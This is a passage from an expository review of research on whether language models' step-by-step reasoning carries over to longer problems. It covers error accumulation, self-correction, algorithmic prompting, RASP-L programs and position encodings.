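In one example, Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, and carnivores are mammals and are not herbivorous. The model must decide whether Fae is herbivorous. After working out that Fae is a carnivore, it can correctly infer either that she is not herbivorous, which settles the question, or that she is a mammal, which doesn't help answer it. Some of the tests used invented words such as "wumpus", so that the model couldn't answer from general knowledge. Others used real words, in statements that were true in some tests and mostly false in the rest. The sentences were simple enough for a program to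 translate each one into logic and check it.

"Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners" gave GPT-3 models eight worked proofs and tested them on 400 problems of each type. Only the best model, text-davinci-002, did better than chance. It handled one-step and three-step proofs well, but its accuracy on five-step proofs fell to chance when the facts appeared in the reverse of the order the proof needed. Yet 93.2% of the individual steps in its five-step proofs with invented words were strictly valid. Failed proofs usually first went wrong at a valid step that didn't help reach the conclusion. The model sometimes returned to the correct proof, but this became less likely the longer it had strayed.

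Two attempted remedies made no significant difference on the hardest five-step problems, where 54.5% of the proofs were correct without them. Generating 40 proofs for each problem and choosing among them by their combined probability gave 56%. Using exemplars that took a wrong path and then backtracked gave 55%. The model sometimes assigned a higher probability to the wrong proof than to the right one, so generating more proofs wouldn't have helped in those cases.

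As in the work of Dziri and colleagues, the models did well on single steps but poorly on complete solutions. But Saparov and He drew the exemplars and the test problems from the same distribution, so a model facing a five-step proof had just seen eight others of that length. It failed because it chose the wrong branch, not because it had to extend a short pattern to a longer problem.

The model did much better when the facts were true of the real world, and its accuracy on those problems didn't drop between three and five steps. It could use what it already knew to skip some of the steps. The model relied on familiar facts when it could, which supports part of the fragment-matching account, but knowledge of wumpuses can't explain its success on shorter proofs about them.

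In 2023, Saparov and colleagues released PrOntoQA-OOD, which extended the test to a complete set of deduction rules and to proofs that combine them. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (Hsiao and Dutta, 2025) used it to compare small open models on six rules, with 100 problems for each. All the models got more than 95% right on rules such as "A is true and B is true, so A and B is true". Proof by cases and proof by contradiction were much harder. On proof by cases, a GPT-2 model with 762 million weights scored 0% and an OpenELM model with 1.1 billion scored 53%. On proof by contradiction, the largest GPT-2 model scored 0% and a Stable LM model scored 22%.

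Both of these rules require a temporary assumption. In a proof by cases, the model assumes that Rex is a cat and derives a conclusion, then assumes that he is a dog and derives the same conclusion. In a longer proof, it also has to keep track of which assumption is in force and when to drop it.

Hsiao and Dutta attribute the jump in accuracy on proof by contradiction to a threshold of about 1.6 billion weights. But the GPT-2 model that scored 0% had 1.54 billion weights and the Stable LM model had 1.64 billion, so size can hardly explain the difference. The Stable LM model also had different training data, and the GPT-2 models had room for only three exemplars instead of eight. Fine-tuning six of the smallest models on sample proofs raised their accuracy above 90% on the four easier rules but had erratic effects on the other two. On proof by contradiction, one model's accuracy rose from 3%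 to 46% and another's fell from 3% to 0%.

Much newer models can sometimes choose their steps well. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a problem for which Vampire, an automatic theorem prover, produced a roundabout proof. GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Grok-4 all found the same short, direct proof. This is only one problem, though, and GPT-5.1's proof was correct but much longer.

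### Deeper problems in 2026

Recent experiments have had mixed results on whether written steps help with deeper problems. Liang and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B solved far more of the long letter problems when it wrote out its steps. But in two other studies, models that wrote out their steps did worse on deeper problems than models that answered directly.

In one of these, *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen, Gemma and Llama models to judge whether statements in propositional logic are true. Some models wrote a formal proof first, while others answered only "true" or "false". They were trained on statements with proofs of up to the median length and tested on statements with longer proofs. The models that wrote proofs tended to do better on two highly varied sets of statements that mostly had shorter proofs, but they did worse on two narrower sets. The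 gap reached 50 percentage points for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on pigeonhole problems, which concern whether pigeons can fit into a limited number of holes without sharing. Proofs for these problems can be exponentially long.

On the deep problems, the models failed mainly because they often didn't finish their proofs and so never gave an answer. They generally called true statements false, or false ones true, less often than the models that answered directly. Tong and colleagues replayed the written proofs in Lean, a proof-checking program, and found that a correct verdict could come with an invalid proof.

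A direct answer can also take less work than the length of the proof suggests. In the other narrow set, judging a statement amounts to checking whether one proposition appears in a list of alternatives. A formal proof may go through the list step by step, but attention can search the whole list at once. The direct models could therefore have solved these problems with fewer sequential steps than the proof. Because there were only two possible answers, they could also have benefited from regularities that wouldn't be enough to produce a 20-digit product.

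Tong and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a one-layer transformer that decided whether one symbol leads to another along a chain. They trained it on symbols close together and tested it on symbols further apart. As they added more separate chains, the accuracy of direct answers on the longer distances fell in proportion to the inverse square of the number of chains, while models that first listed a whole chain were unaffected. But longer chains were harder for the models that wrote lists. Doubling the size of the model's vectors let a direct model learn chains twice as long, while a model that wrote out the chain could learn chains only about 1.4 times as long. In their analysis, they attribute this to attention having to pick out the relevant symbol from a longer list. They don't claim that the larger models failed for the same reason.

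Recursive calls avoid such long lists. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained small transformers to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. A model with a flat chain of thought works from everything written so far, while a recursive model starts a new text for each inner calculation and passes back only the answer. Both learned from the same calculations, the longest of which took 595 tokens to write out. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

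| Length relative to the training limit | Flat chain of thought | Recursive calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0 | 99.3 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5 | 99.3 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 10.6 | 98.6 |
| 3 to 5 | 10.1 | 92.4 |
| Over 5 | 9.7 | 76.4 |

The flat model soon did no better than guessing a digit at random. Its accuracy also fell steadily as expressions were nested more deeply, while the recursive model's stayed high. The recursive model had trouble only with the longest calculations, some of which contained inner texts longer than any it had trained on.

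Yang and colleagues prove that a flat model can imitate a recursive one with only slightly more machinery, so the flat model could in principle have learned the right rule. They explain its failure by suggesting that a simpler rule may fit the training data just as well. For example, a model might have to recognize strings of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. Among strings of up to four characters, only 01 and 0011 qualify, and memorizing those two is easier than learning to compare the counts. A flat chain of thought makes many more such rules possible, because the model also sees everything outside the current calculation.

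They tested this by planting shortcuts in the training data. In one case, the final answer always equalled a number that appeared deep inside the calculation. When they broke this link in the test problems, the flat model still copied the number 92.7% of the time and got only 7.0% of the answers right. The recursive model, which had no access to the number, got 87.3% right. The experiment shows that flat models readily learn a shortcut when the training data contains one, but it doesn't prove that shortcuts caused the failures on longer calculations. The result is consistent with the earlier parity experiments, in which hiding irrelevant tokens let Anil and colleagues' model generalize perfectly.

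In the other study where direct answers did better, the difficulty was choosing a branch. In *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave small transformers a list of links such as "A is B" and asked which of two candidates could be reached from a starting point. They trained five versions of the same four-layer network on paths of three to six links and tested them on paths of seven to twelve. The version with a chain of thought wrote out the shortest path before answering. It did well on the training lengths but had the lowest accuracy of the five on longer paths.

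The two best versions used latent reasoning, in which the network fed its final vector back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. They did this six times before answering, and their training included no intermediate steps. Cheng and Zhang found signs that these networks followed many branches at once. In the version that could use only the six vectors to answer, replacing one of them with a vector from a run on a slightly different set of links often switched the answer. Changes near the start of a path took effect in early vectors, and changes further along only in later ones, as they would if the network were searching outwards step by step.

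The chain-of-thought version had to choose the first link before writing anything else. Its training examples showed the correct path without any search, so nothing in the text could guide that choice. It had learned to prefer points with fewer incoming and more outgoing links, which were more often on the correct path in the training data. When Cheng and Zhang reversed this pattern without changing the answer, the model often chose the wrong first link. The links in the longer test problems were also generated by a different procedure, so those problems may have differed from the training problems in more than path length.

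The conflict between the studies becomes easier to understand when we compare what each task requires at every written step.

| Study | What the next step requires | Did best on deeper problems | Did worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Apply the next operation in a list | Written steps | Direct answers |
| Yang and colleagues | Find the current inner calculation | Recursive calls | Flat chain of thought |
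| Cheng and Zhang | Choose a branch without exploring it | Latent reasoning | Chain of thought |
| Tong and colleagues, narrow sets | Continue a long proof, including dead ends | Direct answers | Written proofs |

Liang and colleagues gave their model the easiest task. The list specified the next operation, and each line repeated everything the model needed. In the expression task, the flat model had to find its place in a growing text, much as GPT-3 did with long additions, and it failed once the text was longer than in training. Neither task required the model to choose between valid steps.

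Search makes it harder to decide what the written steps should contain. If they show only the successful path, as in Cheng and Zhang's training data, the model has to guess which branch to take. If they include the dead ends, as in the proofs of Tong and colleagues, the text can become so long that the model never finishes. The stronger reasoning models of 2026 learn which steps to write through reinforcement learning, whereas all the models in these four studies that wrote steps learned from fixed examples. Their failures on deeper problems are therefore stronger evidence about models that imitate given steps than about models that have learned to search for themselves.

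## Accumulating error over many steps

A model can follow the right procedure and still fail on long problems, because a longer problem gives it more chances to make a mistake. This explanation does not assume that the model took a shortcut or lacked a rule. It also predicts how quickly accuracy should fall with length, so it can be checked against the scores.

### Small errors and long problems

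The per-step error rate, ε, is the probability that a model gets one intermediate step wrong. Suppose that ε is the same at every step, that one mistake doesn't affect the chance of another, and that the model never recovers from a mistake. It then solves a problem with n steps only if it gets all n right:

accuracy = (1 − ε)ⁿ

A model with a 1% error rate at each step would solve 90.4% of 10-step problems, 36.6% of 100-step problems and 0.7% of 500-step problems. It would look quite reliable on a test of short problems.

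Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps at which a model's success rate falls to s:

n = ln s / ln(1 − ε)

A model with a 1% error rate per step could complete about 69 steps before its chance of success fell to 50%. With a 0.1% error rate, it could complete about 693. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would therefore barely change the score on a test of single steps, but the model could solve problems about ten times as long at the same success rate.

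### The two propositions in "Faith and Fate"

Dziri and colleagues proved one proposition about separate steps and another about steps that build on each other. The proposition about separate steps covers any calculation that applies the same function to n inputs and then combines the results. Long multiplication is an example, with each row of working as a separate step. The proof assumes that errors in the rows are independent and that the model always combines the rows correctly. If cₙ is an upper limit on the chance that the final answer is right even though at least one row is wrong, then

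accuracy < (1 − ε)ⁿ + cₙ(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)

The first term is the chance that every row is right, and the second allows for a correct answer by luck. As n grows, the first term approaches zero. In long multiplication, the chance of a lucky answer also falls as the number of rows grows, so accuracy approaches zero.

In the proof, producing a row means selecting the right numbers and then multiplying them. Dziri and colleagues note that errors in either part would accumulate. The result therefore also applies to a model that multiplies perfectly but sometimes picks the wrong digit. Picking the wrong digit was GPT-3's main problem with long additions.

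The proposition about repeated steps covers procedures in which each step uses the result of the one before. Let sₙ be the probability that the value is right after n steps, and let c be the highest probability that a step turns a wrong value back into the right one. Then

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁)

A value that was right stays right with probability 1 − ε, and a value that was wrong becomes right with probability c at most. Applying the inequality over and over gives

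sₙ ≤ c/(c + ε) + (1 − ε − c)ⁿ⁻¹(1 − ε − c/(c + ε))

The second term vanishes as n grows, which leaves an accuracy ceiling of c/(c + ε). (The informal versions of both propositions state that the probability of error "decreases" exponentially. They must mean accuracy, since the proofs show the probability of error rising.) With an error rate of 1% and a recovery probability of exactly c, the formula gives these accuracies:

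| Recovery probability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 39.2% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 90.9% | 56.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 90.9% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Accuracy on long problems thus depends on how c compares with ε. Dziri and colleagues assume that c is much smaller, reasoning that a model with a wrong input can reach the right output only by chance. If errors are spread evenly over k possible outputs, c is roughly ε/k and the ceiling is 1/(k + 1), which is very small when the outputs are long numbers. Parity, however, has only two states, so a second mistake cancels the first. This makes c equal to ε, so accuracy settles at 50%, the same as guessing.

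This reasoning doesn't account for the possibility that a model might detect and correct its mistakes. The propositions would still hold for such a model, but c could be large and the ceiling could be high. They also hold for any solver with a fixed error rate, including a person, so they aren't evidence of a weakness specific to transformers.

They also do not give the length at which accuracy becomes poor, which depends on the size of ε. In Mohsenvand's 2026 tests, each of the four leading models correctly multiplied all 20 of its pairs of 20-digit numbers. Long multiplication takes 400 single-digit multiplications per pair. If the models used that method, each did 8,000 of them without an uncorrected error that changed an answer.

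### Telling accumulation from breakdown

Accuracy can fall on longer problems even when the steps aren't getting worse. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, points out that the share of error-free runs shrinks with length whether the error rate per step is constant or rising. A better test is to measure the error rate at each step, counting only the runs with no earlier errors. When a study gives only final scores, a rougher check is to calculate the accuracy per step that they imply.

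In the last-letter tests of Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, GPT-3 with a chain of thought got 84.2% of four-word lists right, which implies 95.8% accuracy per word, since 0.958⁴ is about 0.842. At that rate it would have got about 60% of 12-word lists right, but it got only 31.8%, which implies 90.9% accuracy per word. The table shows the implied accuracy per word for both prompting methods.

| Words in the list | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
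|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.8% | 98.5% |
| 6 | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| 8 | 91.7% | 97.7% |
| 10 | 91.2% | 97.3% |
| 12 | 90.9% | 97.5% |

The chain-of-thought scores fit neither a constant error rate nor a sudden collapse. Each of the first four words multiplied accuracy by about 0.96 on average, and each word after that by about 0.89. The model's exemplars were lists of two or three words. It may have had a low error rate on lists of about that length and a higher but fairly steady one on longer lists, but five lengths are too few to be sure.

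The word may also be the wrong unit, because the chain of thought joins all the letters in one step that gets longer with the list. The implied accuracy falls much less with least-to-most prompting, which avoids such a step.

Scores on short lists were a poor guide to how far accuracy would fall on longer ones. With four chain-of-thought examples in the prompt, two versions of GPT-3 got 88.6% and 87.0% of four-word lists right, but only 37.4% and 14.0% of 12-word lists.

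Anil and colleagues tested this more directly by examining individual steps. The LaMDA model they fine-tuned on coin flips with exemplars had a roughly constant error rate from early steps to late ones. In models fine-tuned on scratchpads without exemplars, the error rate rose abruptly once problems were longer than those in training.

The coin-flip model's accuracy fell roughly as (1 − ε)ⁿ, as one would expect of a model that applies the same rule at every step. It failed more often on long problems because they had more steps. Accumulation can't explain the other models' failures, because their first few steps were already less accurate on long inputs. The exemplars may not fully account for this difference, since the coin-flip format also makes the next step easier to find.

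### A model's own earlier mistakes

Error rates can rise for reasons other than a procedure breaking down at an unfamiliar length. Sinha and colleagues found one such reason with a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common words a number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model receives one word, adds its number to a running total and writes only the new total.

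All but the two smallest of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

Sinha and colleagues also measured accuracy at each turn. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as the runs went on. The models were almost perfect when they only looked up numbers or only added two numbers. They did slightly worse over time when they kept a running total of numbers given to them directly, and much worse when they also had to look up the numbers. The researchers concluded that the main difficulty was managing the state.

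Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, smaller models still did worse than at the start, presumably because the text was longer. Models with over 200 billion weights remained nearly perfect. As the share of wrong answers increased, accuracy fell in all these models, including the largest. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow a series of mistakes with another mistake.

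This is evidence for the surface-pattern reading, at least for models that answer without working. A procedure that adds a number to the latest total should work equally well whether or not that total is correct. (The scoring would also penalize a model that went back to the true total, but this can't explain much. Without written steps, even the largest models could not reliably add more than six of the numbers at once.)

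Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. It may also have helped that their earlier reasoning was removed from the conversation and their new reasoning did not refer back to old answers. Deleting older turns also helped a model that didn't reason first. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did not eliminate self-conditioning in the Gemma3 models.

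Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one uncorrected error in every 10,000 steps. But a model can add a list in separate groups, so the chain of dependent steps may have been much shorter than the list.

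It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters when a model acts in the world. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) notes that the evidence comes from rewriting models' histories in tasks with no environment. If an agent has saved the wrong file, deleting the record of its mistake doesn't restore the right one.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, build a rising error rate into the formula. They assume that the rate at step d is ε₀ + kd, which gives

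accuracy ≤ exp(−nε₀ − kn(n + 1)/2)

They tested twelve models on tasks such as rearranging a set of objects into a target order. On these puzzles, GPT-4o's accuracy was 78% when the shortest solution had 10 moves, 34% at 30 moves and below 10% beyond 50. If the error rate per step were constant, accuracy of 78% at 10 moves would fall to 47% at 30. Their formula comes close to all three figures if the error rate starts at about 2% and rises by one percentage point every ten steps.

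Guo and colleagues attribute the rise to attention, which they think picks out the state less well as the text grows, but they estimate that the change in attention they measured accounts for only about 11% of the rise. The models also had to find the moves themselves, and puzzles with longer solutions are generally harder to search. Some of the apparent rise in the error rate may therefore come from choosing bad moves.

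They also take the results, in which accuracy drops below 50% at 19 to 31 moves, as support for an architectural ceiling. Any such ceiling can't be a general limit on tracking state, because Gemini 3 Pro later wrote a correct Blocksworld plan with 619 steps.

### How often models recover

Accumulated error matters much less if models fix their mistakes. If a model repairs half of its errors before they affect the answer, an error rate of 1% per step is effectively 0.5%, and accuracy over 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. Measured recovery rates range from zero to well over half, depending on the task and the model.

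Serval found no recovery in one case. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to write the number of records so far, copy a code and add two numbers, or report a duplicate if it had seen the code before. It never lost count in 20 runs. Its error rate for copying and adding was 0.4% to 0.5%, with no clear rise over the run. Its error rate for spotting duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

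Most of the extra errors involved codes last seen at least 150 records earlier or new codes that the model wrongly reported as duplicates. The model did not get worse at spotting codes from 5 or 40 records earlier. A single error rate for the whole task would hide these differences.

Serval then added 10 to one of the counts the model had written. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, the model returned to the true count within two steps. A model following a counting rule would also continue from the wrong number, so this failure to recover is no evidence that the model lacked the rule.

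Agents that see the results of their actions recover much more often. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them, or 52%, without outside help and often within a few steps. The rate was 33% for GPT-5 on web tasks and between 46% and 66% for three other models on computer-use tasks. These rates are far higher than chance would produce, but an agent gets information from seeing the wrong page on a screen that a model doing a sum doesn't get from a wrong carry digit.

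The evidence is mixed on whether models can correct their own errors without outside feedback. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by checking it themselves. In one comparison it cites, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while a much more accurate model corrected only 16.7%. The stronger model made few errors, and those may have been harder to fix. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their running totals, the Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of room for text. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

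*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared how often reasoning models and ordinary ones reached the right answer after at least one detected failure. On tasks that depend on step-by-step computation, the reasoning models did so two to three times as often. On LogiQA2, which the paper classes as pattern matching, the ordinary models recovered more often. *FoE* (2026) reports that many apparent corrections change the wording but keep the wrong value.

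A model can also get the right answer without visibly correcting the errors in its reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests in which researchers inserted errors into models' reasoning. On grade-school word problems, Qwen3-4B explicitly backtracked and recovered in 42.7% of cases. Models from the DeepSeek-R1 family explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases, but in 55% to 78% they reached the right answer with the error still in the text.

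Dziri and colleagues had seen something similar in GPT-3, whose correct answers to multiplication problems often followed faulty working, and took it as a sign of memorization. The 2026 paper rules out memorization for its models and concludes that they have a hidden way of correcting errors. These models recover much more often than luck would explain, so the assumption that c is far smaller than ε doesn't hold for them on short word problems. No one has made a comparable measurement for chains of hundreds of steps, where a small difference in the recovery rate would matter most.

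## Step formats that carry over to longer problems

A scratchpad records each step of a sum but doesn't explain the rule, so the model has to work the rule out from the examples. In November 2022, Zhou and colleagues argued that ordinary prompts were too ambiguous, and that a more explicit prompt could teach a model to solve much longer problems. Later researchers looked for general reasons why only some formats work on longer problems.

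### One sum, several carry rules

Take the sum 182 + 376. A scratchpad shows that 2 + 6 gives a carry of 0, that 8 + 7 gives a carry of 1, and that 1 + 3 plus the carry gives 0. The correct rule is to carry 1 when the total is above 9. But the same three columns also fit the rule "carry 1 when one digit is even and the other is odd", or "always carry 1 from the second column". (The wrong rules in the paper don't quite fit its own sum, but these similar ones do.)

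Zhou and colleagues' remedy, algorithmic prompting, adds the calculation behind each value and some explanation in words. Their addition prompt has three worked sums. In the first, 128 + 367, the working for the right-hand column includes

8+7+0=15, 15>10, 15%10=5, (15−5)/10=1

The % sign gives the remainder after division, so the column's digit is 5 and the carry is 1. Because a formula produces the carry, the model is much less likely to infer a wrong rule for it.

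They tested the prompt on code-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's Codex models, without changing its weights. The table gives the length of the answer for the three arithmetic tasks and the length of the list of bits for parity.

| Task | Longest exemplar | Test length | Algorithmic prompt | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 5 digits | 19 digits | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Subtraction | 5 digits | 14 digits | 65.6% | 16.7% |
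| Multiplication | 6 digits | 7 digits | 79.7% | 5.5% |
| Parity | 8 bits | 20 bits | 95.0% | 50.0% |

The addition result is the most impressive. An accuracy of 90.5% on 19-digit answers implies that the model got about 99.5% of columns right. The test stopped at 19 digits because longer sums began to exceed the model's 8,000-token limit. On parity, the baseline did no better than guessing, and accuracy with the algorithmic prompt fell to about 80% by 30 bits. The multiplication test went only one digit beyond the exemplars, and one of the two numbers was always below 1,000.

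When Zhou and colleagues used the original scratchpad of Nye and colleagues as a prompt, the model did extremely badly. Adding a few details to each line helped a lot. Removing the carry formula from the algorithmic prompt lowered accuracy considerably, as their explanation predicts. In the full prompt, the model copies the unused digits at each step and always takes the last one. Making it look up a digit by its position in the original list instead also lowered accuracy considerably, even though the carry rule was unchanged. The full prompt therefore helped both by explaining the rule and by making the next digits easier to find.

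The remaining mistakes were mostly copying errors. The model never added two digits incorrectly or miscopied a carry into the next calculation, but more than half of its wrong solutions contained an error in copying the unused digits of the second number. Most mistakes happened early, when the most digits were left to copy. Continuing for more steps than the exemplars showed was evidently not the main difficulty.

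### Errors planted in the prompt

To check whether the model was following the written steps, Zhou and colleagues planted errors in them. In 128 + 367, they changed 8+7+0=15 to 8+6+0=15 and left the rest of the line unchanged. Accuracy fell slightly when a minority of the steps contained such an error, and dropped to nearly 0% when every step did.

If the model had taken only the layout from the prompt and relied on its own knowledge of addition, it should have handled both versions. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the model follows the algorithm in the prompt. Their other check supports this, since every sum with a correct answer also had correct steps throughout. In Dziri and colleagues' multiplication tests, by contrast, GPT-3's correct answers often came with faulty steps.

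The planted errors are good evidence that the content of the steps affected the answer, but weaker evidence that the model had learned the whole procedure. In the paper's printed example, each altered digit is one too low but the total is still right. A model that copied this pattern perfectly would have got the right answers, so copying alone can't explain the wrong ones. The model may have added the altered digits correctly and got a total that was too low, or the contradictory steps may have caused other mistakes.

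Incorrect steps did almost no harm in Stechly and colleagues' coin-flip and last-letter tests. GPT-4-Turbo could already do those tasks without exemplars, whereas code-davinci-002 could hardly add long numbers without the algorithmic prompt. A model presumably depends more on the written steps when it has no reliable method of its own.

Even so, the model relied on its earlier training to interpret the instructions in the addition prompt. When Zhou and colleagues cut most of the ordinary language from the prompt but kept the keywords "Len" and "Max", for length and maximum, accuracy dropped a little. It dropped further when they replaced the keywords with meaningless strings, and much further when they used "Str" and "Min", which have other meanings in programming.

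Such a detailed prompt can also interfere with other reasoning. When the researchers put the addition algorithm inside worked word problems, the model became much worse at working out what to add. They then had one copy of the model handle the word problem and send each addition to a second copy that had the addition prompt. On 50 problems with large numbers, this raised overall accuracy from 27.4% to 55.8%. The share of additions done correctly rose from 61.9% to 98.4%, but the share of problems the model set up correctly fell from 70.6% to 57.7%.

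### Short programs for a transformer

Algorithmic prompting showed that the format matters, but it gave no general way to predict which formats would work. In October 2023, Hattie Zhou and a group mostly at Apple proposed a way to do this in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*. Their method uses RASP-L, a small programming language based on the operations of a transformer. Each line of a program corresponds to at most one layer. A program can apply the same operation to every token, or use attention to search the earlier tokens. It can't contain loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. It can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

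The conjecture is that a transformer will probably generalize to longer problems if a short RASP-L program can produce the correct next token at every length, and if the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths. When a model writes out its steps, the program only has to produce the next token of the scratchpad. Generating one token after another supplies the loop that the program lacks.

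Counting is the paper's introductory example. Given 2 and 5, the model must write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. A short program can do this in three steps:

1. Find the start of the latest problem and read the two numbers after it.
2. If nothing has been written yet, write the first number. If the last number written equals the second number, stop.
3. Otherwise, write the last number plus one.

This program doesn't depend on the length of the sequence. Transformers trained from scratch on sequences of up to 50 numbers were nearly perfect at 100, and those trained on 60 or more were nearly perfect at 150. But when every training sequence had the same length, the models didn't generalize at all. A model trained that way can learn to stop after a fixed number of tokens, a shortcut that training on varied lengths rules out.

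If every symbol in a list is different, a model can copy the list by searching the original for the symbol it has just written and copying the next one. Models trained on such lists of up to 40 symbols copied lists of 50 perfectly. When the alphabet had only two symbols, this search found many matches, and the models failed on longer lists. Qian and colleagues had seen much the same problem with repeated digits.

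The researchers also tested the idea without changing the length. They trained a transformer to decide whether all 20 bits of a string were 1, using strings whose last five bits were always 1. The model got every test string right, including those with a 0 among the last five bits. Ignoring the last five bits would have fit the training data equally well, but searching the whole string for a 0 takes only one line of RASP-L.

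This account offers a different explanation of the failures in "Faith and Fate". The RASP-L paper notes that a computation graph depends on the machine that runs the procedure. Sorting a list takes many dependent steps on an ordinary computer but one line in RASP-L. A task with a long computation graph is therefore not always hard for a transformer.

The conjecture has some weaknesses, which the paper largely acknowledges. It doesn't predict how far a model will generalize, and there may be no practical way to find the shortest program for a task. The researchers called tasks "hard" when they couldn't write a simple program for them, which doesn't prove that none exists. The paper also doesn't claim that trained networks contain the programs. But the researchers used the conjecture to redesign tasks and predict the results, which makes it more convincing.

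### A scratchpad that helped and one that hurt

Parity without written steps has no short RASP-L program that the researchers could find, so they designed a scratchpad that does. They put a letter before each bit, and the model writes only the letters of the ones, with a running sign. For 0 0 1 1 0 the text is

a 0 b 0 c 1 d 1 e 0 > + c − d +

A plus means the count so far is even, and a minus means it is odd. After "c −", the model finds c in the input, looks for the next 1, writes that 1's letter, d, and flips the sign. The letters work much like the cursor in Qian and colleagues' tutor method, except that the model has to move from one letter to the next itself.

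Some of the 20 models trained on strings of up to 30 bits got every 50-bit test string right, and all of them did when the training strings went up to 40 bits. Another, much shorter scratchpad gave the last digit of the number of ones and then the parity, but none of the models trained on it generalized significantly to 50 bits. These models still had to count all the ones in a single pass, as the fine-tuned models of Anil and colleagues probably did when they failed.

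In another task, the model had to find the most frequent item in a list. A short RASP-L program can do this directly, and models without a scratchpad generalized well. Even those trained on lists of up to 10 items had a median accuracy of 50% on lists of 60. Other models were trained with a scratchpad that would seem natural to a person but that no short RASP-L program can produce. They learned more slowly and did much worse on lists of 50 items. The steps were harder to extend to longer lists than the task itself, and the final answers were also less accurate. A second scratchpad listed items in order of appearance so that the model didn't have to sort them, but models still did much worse with it than with no scratchpad.

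This result suggests that writing more steps does not always make a problem easier. A step helps only if the model can produce it reliably on longer problems.

The researchers also changed the format of addition, without adding steps. They labelled matching digits with the same letter and had the model write the answer from right to left, so 54 + 37 became

a 5 b 4 + a 3 b 7 > b 1 a 9

Most models trained on numbers of more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers, even when a carry ran through every column. Models that wrote the answer from left to right failed on those sums, because the first digit can depend on every column to its right. They improved when the training data included many long carry chains. This improvement fits the conjecture's condition about varied data, but the 50-digit sums were at most a quarter longer than the training sums.

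### Changing how the model tracks position

Besides adding position labels to the text, researchers can change the position encoding, which is how a network represents where each token is. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) compared several encodings on mathematical and reasoning tasks. Transformers with no position encoding generalized best to longer problems, and the widely used encodings did poorly.

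A transformer without a position encoding can still determine each token's position. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the network can compute 1/t at position t. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that such a network can represent both absolute positions and distances between tokens, and found that in practice it used distances.

They also found that scratchpads helped on some tasks but not others, and concluded that scratchpads are not a reliable solution. This fits the mixed results for parity and the most-frequent-item task.

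Removing the encoding isn't a reliable solution either. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) reports the opposite result: transformers with a learned encoding for each position do better than those without any. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in training. Kazemnejad and colleagues never trained their models on the encodings for later positions, whereas the 2024 experiments included every position in training. The value 1/t is also less useful than a separate encoding for each position, and networks that had only 1/t did badly at finding an earlier token and copying what followed it.

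*Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) tested a language model with 1.1 billion weights on ordinary text. Removing the position encoding reduced errors on texts longer than the 2,048 tokens used in training, but the paper calls this an imperfect solution.

### Keeping only the latest state

Another approach is to stop the model from using old steps. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* with the inductive scratchpad, which is meant to teach the model one rule for producing the next state from the question and the latest state. They separate the states with a special token, hide all but the latest one, and renumber the positions as if the hidden states had never existed, so step 40 looks much like step 2. Least-to-most prompting has a similar aim but leaves the earlier answers in view.

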